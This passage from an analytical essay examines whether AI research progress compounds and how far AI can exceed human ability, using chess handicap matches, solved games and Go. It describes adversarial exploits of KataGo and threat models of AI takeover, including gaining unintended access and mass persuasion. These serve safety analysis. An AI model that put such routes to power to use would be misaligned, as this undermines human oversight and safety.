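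Code output is an even poorer measure, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed what a rise in Anthropic's code output implies. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing what to build, engineers who spend half their time coding could at most double their output, even if coding became instant. A 45-fold rise therefore means that engineers now do much less other work per line of code.

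Some of the new code is probably worth much less than the old. A researcher who used to run two checks on a result might run forty once they take no effort, and learn only slightly more. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value because people can finish many extra tasks that would not have been worth doing before. AI can also raise value without raising volume, by finding one experiment that makes ten others unnecessary.

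### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad's figure for chip research, an eighteenfold fall in productivity between 1971 and 2014, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided the growth rate of chip density, which stayed at about 35% a year, by the number of researchers working on it.

The same history is more encouraging than the fall in research productivity suggests. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled about 4 times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. For the American economy as a whole, estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of research effort went with only about a third of a doubling in total factor productivity.

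This ratio corresponds to λ/β in the growth model. It is above 1 exactly when the returns parameter r is above 1, in which case each doubling comes sooner than the last. The ratio and r differ in value, however. For example, a ratio of 1.4 can go with an r of 1.2.

Estimates for software lie on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such evidence in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group, and concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration in software was plausible. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled this acceleration using a median value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The acceleration dies out at the lower end of this range and is explosive at the upper end.

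The estimates disagree partly because nobody has a good record of research effort. Analysts may count paper authors, contributors to a program or a laboratory's budget, and these grow at different rates. Computing power grew along with the workforce, so if much of the past progress came from bigger experiments, crediting it to people makes the returns to research labour look too high. The studies also measure how fast software became more efficient at a fixed task, and that efficiency may be easier or harder to improve than the ability to do research.

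### Can labour replace computing power?

Eth and Davidson's scenario depends on AI researchers finding better algorithms without a matching increase in chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether this is possible, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how research output would grow if labour increased while compute stayed fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

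| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the output. With 2.6, compute would hardly hold them back.

Whitfill and Wu found both extremes in the same data, depending on how they measured computing power. The elasticity was about 2.6 when they used the total amount, and close to zero when they used the number of experiments it could run at the size of the latest models. Leading models grew so much over the period that a company with far more chips could not necessarily run more experiments at full size. Which estimate is right depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. Data from four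 companies over ten years cannot settle this, and severalfold growth in a workforce is weak evidence about the effects of thousandfold growth.

If compute limits research, its growth determines how fast research advances, and that growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because newer chips suit that work better. It expects this growth to slow too. AI labour has therefore been growing faster than the stock of chips for experiments, which makes the elasticity matter more each year.

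Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Details of the bottlenecks METR examined are redacted.

### Learning from one's own output

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Developers have already used much of the good text that people have written, and increasingly train models on material that models produce. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (July 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves. Nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, rather than open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard. The gains tend to be larger when the check on the system's work is more reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable check, and a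 model's own assessment of its answers is the least.

An early test of that opinion went badly. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school arithmetic problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds because it changed more right answers than wrong ones. Models are much better now, but Chen and colleagues note that almost every new system in their survey still relies on an outside signal, such as running the code.

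Two experiments from 2025 show the difference such a signal makes. In Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model invented programming puzzles and learned from solving them, while a Python interpreter computed the correct answers. The model outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, one copy of a model invented mathematics problems for another, and the solver's most common answer counted as correct. The solver improved at first, but as the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. In longer runs the solver eventually got worse because it was learning its own mistakes.

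Gains can level off even when there is a reliable check. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software faults, and the gain from each further round shrank towards zero. Some of the decline occurred because the easier faults had already been fixed. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. But the same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so this decline may have little to do with AI.

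Their experiment also bears on the value of running many copies. Thirty agents built from one family of models tended to fail on the same faults. A majority failed on 23 of the 55 faults, including some on which all thirty failed. Agents from different companies might have complemented one another better, but the experiment did not test this.

Several mathematical results put limits on self-training, but each depends on its assumptions:

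- **Collapse.** Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple statistical model loses all its variety if each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's output. Something that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a model that only copies frequencies can then never produce it again. The proof assumes that no original data remain. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed for a similar simple model that the error stays bounded if each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing them.
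- **No new information.** By a basic theorem of information theory, processing a model's output cannot add facts about the world that the model lacked. This assumes that nothing enters from outside, not even a person's choice of which outputs to keep. It limits information, not skill. AlphaGo Zero learned no new facts about Go beyond the rules, but became far better at using them.
- **A fixed ceiling.** Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that if every round raises a score that cannot exceed 1, the gains must shrink to zero. A system that starts at 0.6 has at most 0.4 left to gain in all the rounds to come. This assumes that quality has a maximum.

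None of these results rules out compounding in AI research, because that research has outside signals. For example, a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the error on unseen text. The results apply more strongly to choosing a research direction, which Chen and colleagues see as the main bottleneck. They divide this problem into checking whether a proposal is good, which better tests might solve, and deciding what is worth testing, for which they know of no comparable solution.

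### What would compounding look like?

Progress can double in pace without compounding. The table shows three invented histories of a capability index that had been rising by 5 points every six months.

| Points gained in each half-year | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lasting step up | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compounding | 5 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

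After 18 months, the index has risen by 25 points in every case. Measurements as uncertain as METR's could not distinguish the cases by their totals, but another year of data would easily separate them.

Anthropic's safety policy also does not distinguish compounding from a lasting step up in the rate of progress, since both would meet its threshold for accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, that threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

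The most useful evidence would be progress that keeps accelerating over several generations of models, on new tests that nobody has trained for. The acceleration would have to exceed what extra chips and staff can explain, so companies would need to report how much compute they use for experiments as well as for training. If a chip shortage stopped a company's compute from growing and its algorithms still improved faster every half-year, labour would evidently be replacing compute. If progress slowed at once, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute would look closer to zero.

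A shorter time from a new idea to a trained model that uses it would also be evidence that gains are compounding, especially if AI models had caused the speedup. More frequent releases would be weaker evidence, because a company can split one improvement into several releases.

A company could also test the feedback directly by giving some research teams its newest model and others last year's, giving every team the same compute, and comparing how much each team improves a training method. One comparison would measure the current speed-up. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the advantage grows, and whether it grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

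If progress settled at twice its old pace, the result would be harder to interpret. By Cotra's reasoning, AI would have to contribute more each year just to hold that pace, so the feedback would be real but only strong enough to offset the growing difficulty. If progress returned to its old pace while AI's share of the work kept rising, that would be strong evidence against compounding. The scores up to October 2026 make a one-off jump unlikely, but they fit a lasting increase in pace about as well as they fit compounding.

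## How far above people can a mind be without being optimal?

Growth in AI capability could slow down, or never compound at all, and still end far above the human level. Most limits on intelligence also allow this. No machine can solve the halting problem or predict next year's weather day by day, but people can't either. A machine could be far from perfect and still outperform people at nearly everything they do. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an early version of this reply, calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

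### Why the human level is probably not a ceiling

*The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives several reasons to expect no ceiling near human ability. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have far more working memory than brains. Evolution did not shape brains for science, and people are poor at some of its basic skills, such as mental arithmetic. The width of the birth canal restricted the size of the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI adds that AI tends to pass through the human range quickly. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

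In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. A person who plays against Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. The prediction does not require Stockfish to play perfectly, only much better than the person.

These arguments make it very unlikely that human ability is the maximum. They are weaker evidence that machines always pass through the human range quickly. A chess program first entered human tournaments in 1967, playing like an ordinary amateur, and no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997. The arguments also don't show how much extra ability would be worth in each field.

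The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects that we don't know whether superintelligent machines are possible. That is fair for a machine that is better than people at almost everything, but machines already outperform people at some single tasks, and Newport mentions game-playing programs as an example. Games also let us compare strong play with optimal play, because we know what optimal play is in some of them.

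### Solved games

Endgame tablebases contain perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces. As Lichess' *Op1* explains, programmers build them backwards from checkmate. The program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) describes the result as "god chess", in which the words "better" and "worse" no longer mean anything.

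Complete chess endgame tables exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ such positions, and about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight pieces. Lichess has a partial eight-piece table for positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. It takes up 63 tebibytes and covers only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of those that occur in real games. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the programmer syzygy presents software that could in principle build the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware, but does not expect anyone to finish the set before the end of 2030.

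The tables show mistakes by the best human players. In one ending from the 1984 world championship, Garry Kasparov had only one move that would hold the draw, and analysts took about thirty years to prove this. In 2023, Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson drew a game from a nine-piece position that White could have won.

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly from the start, after running as many as 200 computers on the problem over 18 years. They built tables giving the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until every line they needed reached the tables. They had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. To prove that a player can draw, one has to consider every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each.

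Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook won the world title for people and machines in 1994, 13 years before anyone knew how to play perfectly. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was also close to perfect. He lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years, and even an optimal program could seldom have beaten him.

In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa reported that the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw with perfect play. Chess as a whole has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and nobody knows whether White can force a win from the start. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the best programs above 3600 Elo, compared with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. A lead of 718 points corresponds to an expected score of about 98%. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mainly by playing each other.

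Programs rated far above Carlsen still make mistakes. Stockfish defeated Reckless in a final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In these finals, the programs play each opening twice and swap sides. A perfect player could not lose such a match, because it would score at least half the points in each pair of games. Reckless is therefore not optimal, although no person could hope to beat it in a match.

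### Perfect play and winning play

Perfect play in this sense assumes a perfect opponent, so it is not always the best way to beat a weaker one. Suppose a player can choose a safe move that guarantees a draw, or a risky move that loses if the opponent finds one difficult reply and wins otherwise. The safe move is better against a perfect opponent, but if a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, the risky move averages 0.9 against an opponent who finds the reply one time in ten.

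In a handicap chess match, a player who starts without a rook is almost certainly lost against perfect play, and in a lost position every legal move leads to the same result. An endgame table can pick the move that delays defeat the longest, but that may not be the move most likely to make the opponent err. Winning from such a position requires skill at setting problems that a particular kind of opponent will get wrong.

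### Starting a piece down

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that uses a neural network. Volunteers have adapted it to play with fewer pieces than its opponent, and the results roughly measure how large a disadvantage superior skill can overcome.

The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the programs on his home computers. The times are each person's starting time plus the time added after every move.

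| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster rated 2473 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | World top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
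| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

How well people do against Leela depends greatly on how much time they have. Leela's results without a rook correspond to a rating of 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones. Leela still moved at blitz speed in the slow games, so almost all the extra time went to the people. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook, and about 2600 if it gave up a knight. Most grandmasters could therefore expect at least to break even against Leela without a rook if they had enough time. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that for anyone who can win with a long time limit, some shorter limit would make the match fair.

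The programs also improved a lot without coming any closer to solving chess. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against the first version of Leela, which started without a knight. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven against the second version. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the first version used an ordinary network and the second used one trained for handicap games. An ordinary network was already far stronger than any person at normal chess, but it could still be improved a lot at playing from behind.

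Navara's approach suggests how a weaker player can make the most of a material advantage. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that Navara tried to keep his king safe, exchange queens, keep positions simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses, and watch the clock. Leela, by contrast, avoids exchanges, and in Jerusalem it kept positions so complicated that people who started a rook ahead eventually overlooked something. Nobody there beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

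One forum member thought Leela was choosing the "trickiest" moves rather than the strongest, and that this would work less well against other programs. Kaufman replied that avoiding exchanges is right against any opponent, because it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Both could be partly right, since fewer pieces make an advantage easier to use, but the number of errors still depends on who is playing.

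The scores are imperfect evidence. People choose when to play online and may not always try their hardest, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests its own figures are biased in Leela's favour. The slow games in Jerusalem are more reliable, because the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws and ruled out cheating, but only 31 of them were played with a rook missing. Many of the players were also young and probably better than their ratings.

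### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Superhuman programs can also lose to much weaker players who exploit a specific flaw. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, rather than to play Go well in general. In results published in 2023, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

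In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounded KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the same method and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

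Later programs were harder to beat but still vulnerable. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the trick | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers | 81% |
| Using a different kind of neural network | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original trick, even though the defenders already knew what kind of mistake to look for. Go should also be easier to defend than most real tasks, because it has simple rules and a clear winner. Average skill and worst-case reliability can evidently improve at very different rates.

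Supporters of MIRI's view can reply that the attackers had an unusual advantage, because they could play millions of practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. An AI trying to win a real conflict would not let its opponents practise so much. But the company that built the AI could use copies of it to search for weaknesses before any conflict began. The Go results therefore give defenders a reason to look for such weaknesses, but do not guarantee that they will find the ones they need in time.

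### Where is there room above people?

Heninger and Johnson argued that people may already be near the limit of a skill if the task is very easy or too hard for anyone. Neither is true of mathematics, where there is always a harder theorem and chance does not affect whether a proof is correct. The refutation of ETH and the hundreds of open problems that OpenAI's models resolved in 2026 are strong evidence that AI can go well beyond what people have managed, though it still fails at most of the problems it tries.

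Forecasting appears to have much less room for improvement over people, since the trend on ForecastBench pointed to AI only catching up with superforecasters in late 2026. But even a small advantage in accuracy can bring large gains if an agent can use it many times. Someone who wins 52% of independent even-money bets has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000.

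Evidence about persuasion is mixed. In an experiment Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive 64% of the time in debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. They found that special training and instructions could make models considerably more persuasive but also tended to make their claims less accurate.

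These experiments measured changes in opinion, which required no sacrifice from participants, so they are weak evidence that AI could persuade people to hand over their savings or betray their employers. But one model can talk to millions of people at once and needs to persuade only those who are easiest to convince. AI may therefore have little room to outdo human persuaders in a single conversation, but much more across a whole population.

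### Long plans in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give the most detailed argument that extra intelligence would bring little power. They accept that AI could become far better than people at many tasks, but expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer. Beyond some point, they argue, a complicated system is so unpredictable that a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. AI would then be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

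As evidence, Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6, yet the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%, who score about three standard deviations above average.

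The Swedish data also contain evidence for the other side. The chief executives' average rises with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in those with at least 250. This would fit with ability mattering more in larger organisations, although it could also reflect who gets the chance to run them. In any case, differences among people are a poor guide to the effects of abilities that no person has. We could not predict how a basketball player four metres tall would do from the fact that the tallest players do not always score the most.

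Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers can easily train AI to make long plans. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt finishes a 10-step task about 60% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 0.6%. A system rewarded only at the end would therefore have very little to learn from. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, had very limited success outside games. Developers have since used it to train models that reason at length and write software. But programming tasks can often provide feedback along the way, and a ten-year business strategy provides much less.

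A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that a planner can also avoid situations in which only a genius could succeed. An expert pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where the next shot is easy. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strong against schemes that depend on a long chain of predictions, but weaker against an agent that makes slightly better decisions every day for years.

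Barak and Edelman's most useful point is that people facing an AI with long-term goals would have help from other AI systems that write code, find security flaws and check plans. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. In a handicap match, this would be like letting Caruana use Stockfish against Leela. Leela would then no longer benefit from human mistakes, and its missing knight would probably decide the game.

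Chess also suggests a difficulty with this solution. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the people would no longer add anything. If the same happened elsewhere, people's safety would depend less on their own judgement than on whether their AI assistants were reliable and equally capable.

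### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that modern people have more power than ancient people because of knowledge and tools, not better brains. They conclude that we should ask how much power people give an AI system, not only how intelligent it is. Stockfish, an extreme example, is far better than Carlsen at chess but has no power outside the game because it can only output moves.

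They also doubt that many real tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave machines so much room to do better. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The evidence up to late 2026 does not refute either prediction. AI was expected to roughly match the best human forecasters, and the persuasion experiments did not test whether people would act against their own interests.

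MIRI would reply that capability can be a way to get power. A system that is very good at finding security flaws may gain access that nobody meant to give it, and companies may hand over more and more decisions to it because doing so is profitable. The handicap matches support part of this reply, since Leela often starts with less material and ends with more. But they also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because people win when they have enough time and a large enough advantage. Skill can make up for a lack of resources, and resources for a lack of skill, to an extent that depends on the rules.

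Outside chess, people can often choose some of the rules. They can keep a critical system offline, require two people to approve a payment, or delay a decision until someone has checked it. These measures resemble Navara's simple positions and extra time on the clock. They work only if people adopt them early and keep using them even when a faster rival does not. The rules of chess stop Leela from changing the time limit or persuading its opponent to give back the extra rook, but no such rules would restrain an AI in the wider world.

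### When to treat a stronger agent as optimal

People can often reasonably assume that a much stronger opponent will find the best move. A person who leaves a queen undefended against Stockfish should expect to lose it. Security engineers similarly assume that attackers will find any flaw in a system, because a design that survives a perfect attacker will also survive an imperfect one. The assumption is most reasonable when the stronger agent can easily find the move and when underestimating the agent would do much more harm than overestimating it.

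The assumption that a mind is optimal also fails to predict its mistakes. Anyone who modelled KataGo as optimal would have concluded that no amateur could beat it, and would never have looked for the trick that Pelrine used. Treating an AI as unbeatable could lead people to neglect defences that would work. Barak and Edelman think that, in AI safety research, the expectation that AI will be too powerful to stop has drawn attention away from prevention and deterrence. They propose, for example, using AI tools to build provably secure software.

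Treating both players as optimal can predict the wrong winner. If the chess engine Leela and its opponents played perfectly, Leela would lose every game it started without a rook. It beats grandmasters at those odds only because they make mistakes, so a useful model has to include the weaker player's errors as well as the stronger player's skill.

An optimal agent in this idealised sense also uses no resources to think, so the model cannot predict how results change with the amount of computation. During the match with Benjamin, Kaufman raised the limit on Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move. Leela outscored Benjamin in the rest of the match, which Kaufman said could be a coincidence. But Leela also played about 500 games after the change, and its only loss was a technical forfeit. The extra computation needed for such an increase can determine how often people use real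 systems at full strength.

Finally, even a very strong player can lack information that would change its decisions. Leela isn't told how good its opponent is, and plays as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% despite the handicap. When the opening goes badly, it therefore often allows a draw by repeating moves. Weaker players gladly accept, so Leela scores only half a point in many games it would probably have won by playing on. This helps explain why, in Jerusalem, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2417 against the titled players but only 2321 against the whole field.
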